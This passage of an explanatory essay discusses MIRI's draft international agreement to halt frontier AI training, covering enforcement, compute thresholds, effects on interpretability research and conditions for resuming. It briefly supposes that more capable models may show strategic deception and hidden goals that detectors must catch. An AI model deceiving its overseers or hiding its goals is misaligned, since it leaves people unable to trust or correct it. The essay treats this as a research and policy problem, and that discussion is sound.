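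A halt would also have major drawbacks and be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt would sacrifice useful technology, end the American lead in AI, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. Countries would have to track any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their draft permits sabotage and military strikes against illegal projects as a last resort. Some opponents fear that a body strong enough to enforce such a ban could become a permanent global tyranny. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely to concentrate power, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. They think the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but the political will did not exist.

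### Whether a halt would starve the research

Some opponents say a pause would damage the research meant to end it. They argue that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so alignment researchers have to try an idea on a model, see how it fails and correct it. A pause would confine them to the models that already exist. They point to the years before large language models, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. In their view, that period produced mostly theories that turned out to be irrelevant or misleading, including MIRI's.

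The obvious reply is that interpretability researchers have barely begun to explain the existing models. Gao hoped, in the medium term, to understand a version of GPT-1, which dates from 2018. Old models also keep yielding new results, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Anthropic's researchers examined it with the newer Jacobian lens. Researchers could make good use of several years without a new frontier model.

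The reply is weaker for deception. Smith and colleagues warned that the clearest cases of strategic deception may appear only in models more capable than today's. A pause would give researchers more time to build a lie detector but might leave them without the naturally occurring lies they need to test it. A detector that worked on every existing model could also fail on the first model trained after the pause, so developers would still have to resume in small steps.

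Another difficulty is that computer hardware keeps improving. If computing per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as high at the end of a ten-year pause, and companies could then jump to far more powerful models almost at once. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by also restricting research on better AI chips. They would restrict research on training methods too, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would fit under their limit in a little over four years.

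How long the halt should last depends on its purpose. Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035, so someone who shared his optimism and objected to frontier AI only because its goals can't be read might accept a halt of under ten years. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and want an agreement that could last for decades.

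### What interpretability could do under MIRI's draft

Interpretability isn't on the draft's list of restricted research, which covers better methods of training general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips. Companies could keep running their existing models in monitored facilities, so researchers could still record activations, train probes and steer a model's behaviour.

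Training new tools would be subject to the same limits as other training. Runs of up to 10²² operations, which take 16 H100s about a week, would need no approval. Training a natural language autoencoder, which starts as two copies of the model it describes, would probably count as further training of an existing model. The draft caps such training at 10²³ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token could train on about 17 billion tokens before reaching the cap. Most published interpretability work would fit well within that limit.

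The rules could still hinder interpretability research. Above 10²² operations, researchers could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new method that needed more computing would have to wait for permission. A discovery about how models learn could also fall under the restrictions, because it might show people how to train models more efficiently. The draft lets officials make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, even above the main limit, but leaves the details to them.

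A halt might nonetheless help interpretability research more than the rules hindered it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, many of whom would need other work. The draft cites a precedent from 1994, when an international centre began employing former Soviet nuclear scientists on peaceful projects. If a tenth of the AI researchers moved to interpretability, the field would gain about 500 people. However, a halt would not by itself give outside researchers access to the companies' model weights.

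### What would justify starting again

Most supporters of a halt don't want it to be permanent. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could properly steer it. He also said that nobody knows how to look inside current systems and understand what has developed there.

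Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- Any further development takes place in a cautious project under global monitoring.

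Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, which go well beyond the Future of Life Institute's two. Neither list includes a specific interpretability result, such as a detection rate that auditors must reach on models with hidden goals. Amodei's "MRI" comes closest to a technical milestone. He hoped to have it before AI became transformative, but in 2025 he didn't make further development conditional on it.

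Supporters of a halt have a reason not to name a measurable standard for lifting it. MIRI thinks that even if developers could reliably read a model's goals, they still couldn't give it better ones, so no interpretability result would satisfy MIRI on its own. But without a standard, a company told to prove its model safe wouldn't know what to prove, and a government that wanted to keep the halt for other reasons could always say that the experts didn't yet agree.

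The conditions are also hard to reconcile with MIRI's own argument. If people can properly test a theory of alignment only once, on a superintelligence, then a long record of success with weaker systems can't show that the methods will work on that one attempt. Experts would have to base their agreement on the theory itself, supported by whatever tests on weaker systems had confirmed. MIRI also believes that very few people today can tell a sound alignment proposal from a fatal one, which raises the question of whose agreement should count.

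Under the draft, governments would decide whether to relax the limits, and the United States and China would each have a veto. A scientific breakthrough would therefore end the halt only if it persuaded both governments.
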